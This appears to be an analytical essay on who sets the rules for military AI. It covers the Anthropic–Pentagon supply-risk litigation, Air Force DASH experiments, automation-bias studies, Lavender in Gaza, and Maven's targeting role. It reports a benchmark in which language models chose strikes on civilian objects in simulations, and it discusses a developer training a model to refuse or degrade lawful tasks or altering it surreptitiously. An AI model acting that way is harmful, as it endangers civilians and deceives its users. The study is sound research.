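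Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

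### Why the majority saw influence over a model as a risk

The majority read the 2018 act as covering the risk that anyone may "manipulate" a product's design or operation to "deny" its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority, which did not doubt that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic answered that it had no back door or remote kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber".

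This is consistent with Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot interfere with a deployed model. The Pentagon will want newer models, and only Anthropic can train the next Claude. That training could make Claude refuse a lawful task or perform it badly, so the Pentagon could lose a function at the next update even if the current version is safe from interference.

Government lawyers feared that Anthropic might alter a model "surreptitiously" before delivering it. Whether the Pentagon's own tests would catch such a change is a factual question. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon's record did not explain why its tests could not detect hidden biases, and that many other suppliers of defence software could also slip in unwanted functions. The Pentagon does depend on Anthropic in the way the majority described, but it depends in the same way on every company that trains models for it. Anthropic differed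 because it had refused a contract term, and the majority accepted that refusal as the reason for its exclusion.

Henderson thought the statute required more than influence. The word "manipulate" appears in it alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which suggested to her that Congress meant subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary where Congress's own words point to different threats.

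The majority's reading could also matter for decision-validity rules. A developer might train a model to withhold a targeting recommendation until a second source confirms it. That safeguard might reduce mistakes, but it would also deny the user a function, and the Pentagon could arguably treat the safeguard as a supply-chain risk if it had not asked for it. A cautious developer would be wise to get the safeguard written into the specification.

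### The case for each side

The government's best argument is that the public has more control over the armed forces than over a company's terms of use. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can restrict what the armed forces do. A company's terms can also be hard to apply in combat. For example, an officer about to switch a Patriot battery to automatic fire could not reasonably be expected to call a supplier to ask whether this counts as "lethal autonomous warfare". A system that combines models from five companies might have five sets of limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objected that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

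Anthropic's best argument starts from its knowledge of Claude. Amodei told Michael in January that the company's proposals came from understanding how "these particular models behave", including how they fail, and did not second-guess the Pentagon's operational expertise. A helicopter maker can warn against flying above a tested altitude without taking command of the helicopter. In a public statement, Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Anthropic also claimed the ordinary freedom not to sell its product for a purpose it rejects. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer told the appeals court in May that the government could just not buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs.

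A developer's technical knowledge supports Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons better than its limit on surveillance. A developer may well know that its model makes too many mistakes to fire weapons without human supervision. Mass surveillance is troubling even if the model works perfectly, and whether the law should allow it is a political question on which a developer has no special authority. Anthropic also had a technical concern about surveillance, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But it said that removing the limits would contradict its values, so good test results would not necessarily have ended the dispute.

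Democratic accountability is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose its own terms and to stop buying from a supplier that rejects them. It is a weaker reason to bar every military contractor from dealing with that supplier, and the government's own lawyers conceded that the order to do so had no basis in statute.

### What the dispute did not decide

The two sides argued about which uses the contract should permit, not about how much confidence or checking a recommendation needs before someone acts on it. Even if the Pentagon had accepted both of Anthropic's limits, an officer could still have approved a strike on a confidence score of 0.94, because a strike that a person approves is not fully autonomous. Neither limit would have required a score of 0.95, a newer picture or a second source. An "any lawful use" term would not have required these either, since it removes the supplier's restrictions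 and leaves the armed forces to choose the threshold.

Claude also seems to have had little direct role in identifying individual targets. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes it as an add-on to Maven that helps operators work with other components and does not itself recommend targets. CSIS describes a somewhat larger role for language models. A former Maven technology chief said they can find patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts develop courses of action. Such outputs need rules about their sources and about how they can be challenged, but the dispute did not address those rules.

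### What rival suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI says the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This restriction depends on the government's own rules, whereas Anthropic's would have applied even where those rules allowed the use. Directive 3000.09, for example, allows autonomous weapons that pass its reviews. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei, who was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract, dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater".

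Google and SpaceX have also agreed to provide their technology on classified networks, according to CSIS. Hegseth's January instruction covers any Pentagon contract for AI services, so their agreements presumably include the "any lawful use" term too. A supplier that accepts this term gives up only the influence that would be written in the contract, where the buyer could read it. It can still influence decisions through training, interfaces and updates.

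### The neglected role of integrators

Palantir, the prime integrator of Maven's software, had more influence than Anthropic over what a targeting officer sees, but it was not a party to either lawsuit. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) argues that discussions of military AI neglect integrators. When a system fails, the cause may be how an integrator connected a sound model to an organisation that did not understand it, but people tend to blame a design fault or user error.

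Müller and colleagues use Japanese naval codes in the Second World War as an example of how users can give secrets away even when developers regard a cipher as secure. In 1942 Japanese operators kept reusing codewords for locations, which helped American codebreakers work out that an attack on Midway was coming. Müller and colleagues think better integration would have included training and a protocol that varied the codewords. Similarly, an integrator undermines a reliable classifier by displaying two flags from the same video as separate confirmations.

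Müller and colleagues write about AI that advises leaders on whether to go to war. Their argument is in some ways easier to apply to targeting, because investigators can often find out whether a vehicle was a launcher, while nobody can establish what would have happened if a state had not started a war. Armed forces could therefore measure some of an integrator's mistakes, such as how often a display presents old data as current.

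Integrators can also be too weak to insist on a safeguard. They need to understand both the engineers and the officers, who often know little about each other's work, and a powerful user can overrule them or end their contract. Users may also ask for a simpler system even if it is less accurate. When the US military tested planning software in 2003, users kept asking for one simple way to enter information and avoided the richer but more complex method. An integrator who gives officers a single green light instead of three separate conditions may be doing what the officers asked for.

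Müller and colleagues recommend strengthening the integrator's role through mandatory training, regular discussions with users throughout a system's life, minimum standards for integrators' responsibilities, and thorough documentation. Commanders need this documentation to question how the integrator has connected the data feeds.

Palantir, whose Maven contract has a ceiling of more than $1 billion, is a much stronger integrator than the vulnerable consultants Müller and colleagues describe. Müller and colleagues also suggest that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office leads integration in the US military, whereas CSIS gives Palantir the main role in Maven's software. Both can be true, but the office and Palantir might then each assume that the other has checked whether two confirmations are independent.

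### Reliance on one supplier

Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified networks, and Maven's language functions had depended on Claude. Michael said the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily start using other models, because connecting them to classified systems takes a lot of work. The United States began striking Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order, and reportedly used Claude through Maven in that war.

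A buyer in this position has little power over the rules built into a product. It can demand test results, object to a default setting or reject an update, but the supplier knows the buyer cannot switch suppliers quickly. Dependence can also hurt the supplier. The Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic gave it a reason to treat the company's refusal as an operational danger and not just a failed negotiation.

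Palantir says its software can work with many models. That makes it easier to connect a replacement for Claude, but the replacement will make different mistakes. Checks that staff developed around Claude's weaknesses may miss the new mistakes, so the Pentagon would need new tests, new training and a new legal review. Keeping two models available would give the Pentagon more bargaining power and let staff compare the models' answers, though the comparison would not reveal mistakes that both models made.

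Michael promised that the Pentagon would never again be "single-threaded with any one model". His promise does not cover Maven, the platform that connects the models. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense made Maven a formal acquisition programme, and the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system. The Pentagon may soon be able to replace a language model more easily than it can replace the company that decides how the model's recommendations appear on screen.

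## What experiments and exercises show about judging AI recommendations

Armed forces can test a supplier's tool against their own staff before letting anyone act on its recommendations. The best-known tests are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. A NATO white paper of March 2026 cites a DASH result in which AI tools produced recommendations 90% faster than people, and 97% of the AI's recommendations were valid, compared with 48% of people's. Whether these figures give officials a good reason to require very little checking of machine-made plans depends on what the Air Force counted as a valid plan.

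### The tasks and teams in DASH

The Air Force ran three two-week rounds of experiments in Las Vegas in 2025, each covering one kind of decision that air battle managers make when they direct aircraft and other forces. In April, the tools had to work out which actions toward something on the battlefield, from attacking it to resupplying it, were possible, permissible and desirable. According to the Air Force's account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), four company teams and one military team built software for American and Canadian crews. The crews worked through a scenario unaided, then through similar ones with the software, and their average decision time fell to about a seventh of what it had been. The aided runs came second, so practice may explain part of the gain.

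In July the tools chose weapons for targets that someone had already identified. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. The September round required complete courses of action, such as a bomber's route and the refuelling and surveillance it would need. British operators joined the Americans and Canadians. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) gives the figures that NATO cites.

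In May 2026 a larger experiment, MASH, linked the three tasks so that one company's output became the next company's input. A captain quoted in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) said that with the tools, the captain's team could complete five or six taskings in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had previously taken.

| Round | Task | Software teams | Reported speed | Reported quality |
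|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Find possible and permissible actions | 5 | Decision time cut to about a seventh | Errors on a par with people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 7 | Ten plans in about 8 seconds, against three in 16 minutes | Errors on a par with people's; one tool about 70% valid |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Produce complete plans | 7 | Up to 90% faster | 97% valid for the best tool, 48% for people |
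| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | 7 | Five or six taskings in the time of one | No validity figure in Henley's account |

### Plans that would not have worked

The July figures on speed come from Major General Robert Claude, who added in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that the machine plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, which makes them harder to catch. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general gave the example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. The general blamed the two-week schedule, which left too little time to build in checks.

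Days earlier, the official release had reported that the tools were about as accurate as people. Both statements can be true if the human plans also contained many errors, and they may have, given the 48% in the next round.

The reported speeds also leave out the time needed to check the output. If an officer needed two minutes to check each of the ten machine plans, the checks would take 20 minutes, longer than the crews took to write three plans of their own. No officer could read 6,000 solutions, or 300 per problem, in an hour, so the crew would have to rely on the software's ranking and look at the first few. If 70% of the 6,000 were valid, 1,800 would be unworkable, and it would matter a great deal whether any of those ranked near the top.

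The September round doesn't show whether developers had fixed the weather problem. According to Henley, the simulation could not fully include weather, so staff manually added effects such as closed airfields. A tool might have scored 97% without accounting for when clouds rule out an infrared weapon.

Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiments, gave other reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave the crews problems outside their normal training and an hour to solve them. People and software received the same briefing, with about 20 pages of documents, but people forgot parts of it under pressure. The company behind the 97% tool had reformatted all the data and translated the narrative sections so that its software could use them. A headquarters at war would need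 someone to redo that work whenever the data changed. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

### How the scoring rule shapes the result

Henley does not say how many operators or plans the September round involved, who did the scoring, or what "viable and tactically valid" means. Breaking Defense reports that the Air Force evaluated the plans. For the July round, the U.S. Air Force's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025) listed decision speed, correctness, completeness and user experience as criteria. It also included questions about how many decision opportunities the team missed and how confident the operator was. These are sensible questions, but "correctness" still needs a definition.

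Suppose a tool produces 100 plans, and 97 of them use aircraft with enough fuel and weapons that can reach the target. An engineer might call all 97 valid. A pilot might reject 15 of those because the weapon won't work in that day's weather. A staff officer might reject another 22 because they need a cyber or space operation that nobody has authorised. The share of valid plans is then 97%, 82% or 60%, depending on which of three reasonable definitions is used. The staff officer's objection is realistic, since Ohlund notes that an air battle manager has no authority to order space or cyber effects.

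The measured speed advantage also depends on how speed is defined. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the July tools made recommendations sixteen times faster than people (*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*). Breaking Defense divided the number of plans by the time and got a factor of about 400. The first measure may reflect how long a crew waits for advice, while the second rises when software produces more options, including unwanted ones.

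The September comparison also measures the best tool against people's typical performance. If all seven tools had a true success rate of 90% at producing valid plans and each submitted 30 plans, luck alone would raise the best score to about 97% on average. Luck could not explain the whole gap between 97% and 48%, but a buyer should still want the results of all seven tools and a second test of the winner on new problems.

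Even if the 97% figure were accurate, it would apply only to generating courses of action, which is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's model. If each step succeeded 97% of the time and errors were independent, only about 67% of plans would get through all 13 steps without an error.

In MASH, the operators served as "expert evaluators" while the developers sat behind them and changed the software in response. Although this is a good way to improve a tool, the evaluators have helped design what they are judging, so their judgments are a poor basis for certifying it. Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*) that analysis of the data was still under way. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that in a later DASH, software from the Air Force's own laboratory showed companies performance measures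 for each trial as they worked. Companies could then tune their tools to those measures, including any that were badly chosen.

The scorer therefore has some of the power of a rule-writer. If a ministry drops a human check because a tool is "97% valid", the scorer's definition of validity becomes part of the rule. Commanders who would have taken the weather into account when judging validity need to know if the scorer did not.

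### Scarlet Dragon and the size of a targeting staff

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps has developed its use of Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Emelia Probasco reported in a 2024 study for CSET that about 20 people using Maven could match the efficiency of a targeting cell that had employed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps also set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people split these equally and worked without pause, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

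The comparison covers only the number of staff and the work they completed. It does not show what share of the targets were genuine, how often staff rejected Maven's suggestions or how much civilian harm the strikes would have caused. The 2003 cell also faced a real enemy and used older communications and software, so the difference cannot all be attributed to AI. A fairer test would give two staffs the same targets and equipment but let only one use the AI functions. Because organisers know what they have placed on a training range, they could also count mistaken identifications.

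Such a count matters because a smaller staff means fewer checks as well as less work. Some of the 2,000 people were probably duplicating each other's effort, but duplication also lets a second analyst notice the first one's mistake. A commander can reasonably accept fewer analysts if the exercise shows that errors stay low, but the published comparison does not establish whether they do.

### How people respond to machine advice

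Even when scores are accurate, officers may accept bad recommendations too readily (automation bias) or reject good ones because they come from a machine (algorithm aversion). Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for both in a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants did an identification task in a security setting, with advice from a human or an algorithm.

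People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short course that moves officers from the first group into the second could therefore make their decisions worse. Reliance also depended on how difficult the task was and whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent. Whoever describes a targeting tool to officers may therefore influence how often they overrule it, without changing the threshold.

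The participants were civilians, and public experience of AI has grown a lot since. In May 2025 researchers ran a similar experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the nine countries. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the results suggest training could reduce automation bias, but that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Cadets also differ from the public in age, education and how they were selected. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to randomly assign some cadets to a course and test them all afterwards, ideally when they were tired and short of time.

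Studies of serving officers involve people closer to those who approve strikes. Wood and colleagues cite *AI, trust, and the war room*, a conjoint experiment in the US military. In a conjoint experiment, people judge descriptions of systems whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each feature affects participants' judgments. This can show which safeguards officers say they value, but not whether they would stop a real strike because one was missing.

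Another experiment put participants in a position like that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be false. *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, reports evidence of automation bias in both people and language models. An undergraduate survey experiment is weak evidence about nuclear command, but the result for language models is worth following up because an armed force might be tempted to have one model check another's recommendations and count that as a second opinion.

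### Disagreement among officers and lawyers

Letting a profession set the rule would be easier to justify if its members agreed with each other. De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable Protection*, tested for such agreement in judgments of proportionality. They presented dilemmas about civilian deaths in attacks on legitimate military targets to legal and moral experts in 11 countries, military officers in two countries, and laypeople. They judged each group's reliability by whether its members agreed, responded to relevant facts, and resisted biases.

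Unlike the laypeople, both the experts and the officers responded well to relevant facts. But neither group reached reasonable agreement on what proportionality allowed, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer either lawyers or officers on the ground that their profession has a settled answer.

Suppose five experts look at the same target and would accept at most 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 civilian deaths. All five might lower their limits if the target became less important, which would show that they understand the principle. But the limit applied in a real strike would still range from 2 to 50, depending on who was on duty.

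A panel could make the limit less dependent on any one expert. The median of those five answers is 10, and it would stay at 10 if a still more permissive expert replaced the one who would accept 50. But the median could still be wrong, and panelists who all come from one profession could overlook the same things. The experts' disagreement is another reason to let political leaders set the bounds.

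In a follow-up, *In Bello Proportionality*, three of the researchers argue that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. They suggest approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which starts from the character of a good decision-maker instead of a formula. That may help in choosing and training commanders, but it gives a software team nothing to implement, and two commanders of good character could still choose different limits.

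The strongest reply in defense of the professions is that surveyed experts answer outside their institutions. A real commander has orders, a legal adviser and a superior to consult, and colleagues may talk each other out of extreme positions. Researchers could test this by having staffs discuss each case before answering. If the answers converged, the researchers would also need to check that each group had not simply adopted its most senior member's view.

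The same disagreement affects AI training. If a developer asks one military lawyer to label attacks as proportionate or excessive, the model will learn that lawyer's threshold. Another lawyer may find its answers wrong even if the model matches the first lawyer perfectly. Averaging several lawyers' labels would hide their disagreement, so a test report should show how large it was.

### A benchmark of legal risk in language models

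Language models that propose courses of action directly raise the question of whether those actions are legal. The 2025 benchmark *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, by Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 in 90 simulated crises across three regions. The models played nations over several turns and chose actions from a fixed catalogue. Drinkall counted attacks on civilian objects and on dual-use objects, which serve both civilian and military purposes. The benchmark also assigned actions simulated casualty values and recorded the average and maximum.

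All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, nearly four times Gemini 2.5's average of 0.90. The average simulated casualty value rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones, an escalation that a test asking each model a single question would have missed.

Drinkall concludes that choosing a model means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. The procurer therefore sets part of the rule, but may think the decision is only about price or speed. Replacing one of these models with another could change the number of unlawful proposals reaching a commander, even if the confidence threshold and the approval procedure stayed the same.

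The benchmark's results depend on its scoring rule as much as DASH's do. Drinkall chose the actions in the catalogue and how many casualties each one represented, and a different catalogue might have produced different rates. The study compares models with each other, not with human staffs, so it cannot show whether a model would propose more unlawful attacks than the people it assists. It also used general-purpose models without military adaptation. Drinkall presents it as a proof of concept and does not claim to predict how adapted systems would behave.

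Drinkall's published results cover only these three models, all old by the standards of December 2026, so they are not a sound basis for approving or rejecting a current model. Newer models have been tested in other ways, such as the simulated nuclear crises in Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). That test concerned escalation between nuclear powers, so its results cannot update Drinkall's rates for attacks on civilian objects. A buyer could run Drinkall's simulations on the model it plans to use.

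### Experiments on who sets the rule

None of this work randomly varies who sets the rule. In DASH, the organisers supplied the constraints, such as rules of engagement, and everyone worked within them. The reliance experiments vary the advice and the people receiving it. *Unreliable Protection* asks people in different professions for a judgement, but does not test what happens when one profession has to apply a rule written by another. The results can show that a rule needs better evidence or a second check, but not whether commanders or developers write better rules.

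The closest evidence is historical. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) includes air-defence incidents in the US Army and Navy among its case studies. On the Navy's Aegis ships, the captain approves the conditions under which the system may engage automatically. The Army's Patriot crews relied more heavily on their system's automation in 2003, when they shot down a British and an American aircraft and killed three airmen. This comparison doesn't establish that the captain's control over the rule prevents such errors, because the two services also differed in equipment, training and airspace, and an Aegis ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655.

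A proper test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could give several staffs the same classifier, error rates and targets, and randomly assign each staff a threshold set by a developer, its commander, a lawyer or a mixed panel. They would count wrong strikes, missed targets and justified refusals. In half the trials, they could change the share of genuine targets without warning to see which staffs noticed and whether they had the authority to adjust the threshold. A group that chose the best initial threshold might be the slowest to revise it.

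The experiment would also need one condition in which every staff used the same threshold but heard a different account of who had set it. Officers might question a number from an engineer that they would accept from a general. In *Outcome Bias and Expertise*, Broude and Levy (2019) used written scenarios to study both decisions made under uncertainty and later judgements of whether those decisions were proper. Researchers could use the same method to study blame, adding a line about who wrote the threshold to test whether investigators judge an officer more harshly for departing from a lawyer's rule than from a company's.

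Existing exercises could accommodate much of this. In the later DASH, the rules of engagement changed while crews were working, so organisers could have varied who translated each change into software. NATO Allied Command Transformation plans to feed rules of engagement, commander's intent and legal thresholds into an automated targeting system, and scheduled trials for June and September 2026. Someone has to turn each of these inputs into settings. If the organisers record who does this, how long it takes and how often the result differs from what the commander meant, they will have evidence that the current figures on speed don't provide.

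## Who set the rules in practice: Gaza, Maven and the Minab school strike

There are no experiments on who sets the rules, so the best evidence of how armed forces divide this work comes from recent wars. That evidence is rough because governments keep their targeting rules secret, and most of what the public knows about them comes from officers and officials who spoke to journalists anonymously.

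### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Israeli intelligence officers used two systems to generate targets in Gaza. Gospel recommends buildings to attack, and Lavender rates people. The Israeli military has spoken fairly openly about Gospel. Aviv Kochavi, its chief of staff until January 2023, said later that year that the system had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 war in Gaza, whereas analysts had previously found about 50 a year there.

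Lavender became public through an investigation by Yuval Abraham, *‘Lavender’: The AI machine directing Israel’s bombing spree in Gaza*, which +972 Magazine published in April 2024 with its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war told Abraham that Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. They said that at its peak it marked about 37,000 people as potential targets.

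Somebody has to decide how high a rating makes a person a target. One officer said the length of the list kept changing because it depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. Under a broad definition, Lavender also picked out police officers and civil defence workers. On days when too few people had a high enough rating, the army attacked people with lower ratings, and superiors kept demanding more targets. Abraham does not name anyone who approved these changes. Another officer recalled adding about 1,200 people, without being asked, to a system that tracked suspects to their homes, because the number of attacks had fallen. The officer said that in retrospect it seemed a serious decision, and that "such decisions were not made at high levels".

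If these accounts are right, the threshold depended on how many targets were available. That is hard to defend under any theory of how to set a threshold, because killing the wrong person does no less harm when a unit has run out of highly rated names.

The officers also said that about two weeks into the war, the army approved the use of Lavender's lists after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found about 90% of them correct. From then on, by their account, officers did not have to look at the intelligence behind a rating. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

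A sample of 300 names is large enough to be useful, because the margin of error around 90% is only about three percentage points. The weakness is that staff counted a link to Hamas as correct. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, whose police and rescue workers are generally civilians in law unless they fight. A civil defence worker could count as a correct output and still be an unlawful target. The 90% also applied only to the cut-off and definition in use when staff drew the sample, so it didn't show how accurate the outputs were on days when the army used a lower cut-off.

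A separate rule limited how many civilian deaths the army would allow in an attack. Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed 15 or 20 for a junior militant, and that it several times allowed more than 100 for a senior commander. One source told The Guardian that the limit fluctuated and was once as low as five. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that Israel's high command had issued an order on 7 October 2023 letting mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians. The high command thus seems to have set the limit on civilian deaths, while the rating cut-off was changed at a much lower level.

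Of the two rules, the limit could do far more harm. If a strike on a suspected junior militant kills 20 bystanders, the most the limit allowed, and one suspect in ten is really a civilian, the strike kills 20.1 civilians on average. Lavender's error accounts for only 0.1 of those deaths. The difference is smaller for the many strikes that will have killed fewer people than the limit allowed.

Military lawyers may have approved this policy. One officer told Abraham that the army's international law department had never before approved such high collateral damage. The Israeli military treats its lawyers' findings on lawfulness as binding, so their approval would have removed one of the few checks that could have stopped the policy.

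The Israeli military denies much of this account. It told The Guardian that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that it does not strike when it expects excessive civilian harm. It acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules had changed after 7 October but maintained that they were lawful.

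The denial that any such system exists is hard to reconcile with a lecture that a colonel in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave in early 2023. According to The Guardian, the colonel described a tool that starts from known militants, ranks other people by their resemblance to them and applies a threshold. The colonel said that the army had used it in Gaza in 2021 and that people made the final decisions. The lecture predates the war, so it does not show how officers used Lavender in late 2023. It remains disputed whether 20 seconds was normal practice or one officer's habit, whether the 90% figure is accurate, and how many strikes began with a rating.

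Nobody has publicly been held accountable for a strike based on Lavender. The International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants in November 2024 for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, but the court's public summary focuses on the denial of food and other essentials and does not mention targeting software. A prosecutor who wanted to bring a case over Lavender's rating threshold would first have to find out who set it.

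### How Maven turns data into a strike order

The US military's Maven Smart System covers more of the targeting process than Lavender does. CSIS reports that Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources for its version in 2024 and has added many since. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the work Maven does used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand.

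| Step | What the software does | What people decide or validate |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Puts drone video, satellite images, radar and intelligence reports on one map | Which sources to connect |
| Detect | Labels possible targets in images and video | Whether each label is right |
| Develop | Summarises documents, finds patterns across detections and may suggest targets | Whether the object is a lawful target and worth attacking |
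| Match | Proposes and ranks aircraft or other means of attack | Which one to use |
| Order | Sends the order to the unit that will strike | Whether to strike |
| Assess | Shows live video of the result | Whether the strike worked and whom it harmed |

Validation in the second step is fairly simple. An analyst looks at the yellow box and confirms or corrects its label, such as "lorry". The label does not establish whether the lorry is a lawful target, which is a question for the third step.

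A building that is already on a target list may skip detection. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), AI mostly helps the US military identify unknown or moving targets, whereas fixed sites come from lists people have compiled over decades. For a fixed site, the analyst therefore has only an old database entry and no new label to validate.

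Several organisations can change how Maven handles these steps. From 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produced the models that analyse images, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the platform's licences and managed its text functions. A March 2026 memo moved oversight of the whole platform to the AI office. Palantir maintains the software. Users can write some of the logic themselves with a tool called Maven Logic, which, according to CSIS, lets people who cannot program build, test and release functions based on language models. A staff officer could presumably use it to filter or summarise intelligence on targets, and colleagues might then rely on a filter that no tester or lawyer has seen.

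Stanley (2026) told Congress in May that the Maven team places engineers alongside soldiers to study how they work and build tools for them. At a conference in September, he said that operational users, in turn, take the process and "reconstruct it" (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). This collaboration probably produces better tools, but it also makes it hard to tell afterwards who wrote a given rule, unless somebody records each change and who approved it.

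Harper reports that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Stanley credited the system with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI rely on it too much, which is a reason for concern about Maven's many new users, although nobody has published a test of whether they do the same.

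The language model behind some of these functions is also changing. After the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon expected to finish moving its classified work off the company's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### Maven's first years in Somalia

American forces began using Maven's image-recognition models at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examines what happened to civilians afterwards. The Intercept published the investigation simultaneously under the title *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026).

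Airwars has recorded alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007, with a minimum civilian death count for each. Shabibi used these records to compare the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the totals, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
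| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths rose mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. The statistical evidence for an increase in deaths per strike is weak, because civilian harm followed roughly 9 of the 64 earlier strikes and a little over 30 of the 153 later ones, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

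Maven might still have contributed to the larger number of strikes, since one of its aims was to find more targets faster. But the rules changed in the same period. In March 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, forces there needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. The administration loosened this standard and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Near certainty is an action threshold, and in Somalia presidents decided whether it applied. The change came about nine months before Maven, so part of the "before" period already had the looser rule, which makes the comparison even less reliable.

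The Pentagon has not disclosed which strikes used AI. A researcher with those records could compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules, and Shabibi accepts that large conclusions are nearly impossible without them. The study still casts doubt on the claim that early Maven made targeting safer for civilians, because supporters of that claim have no public evidence that harm fell.

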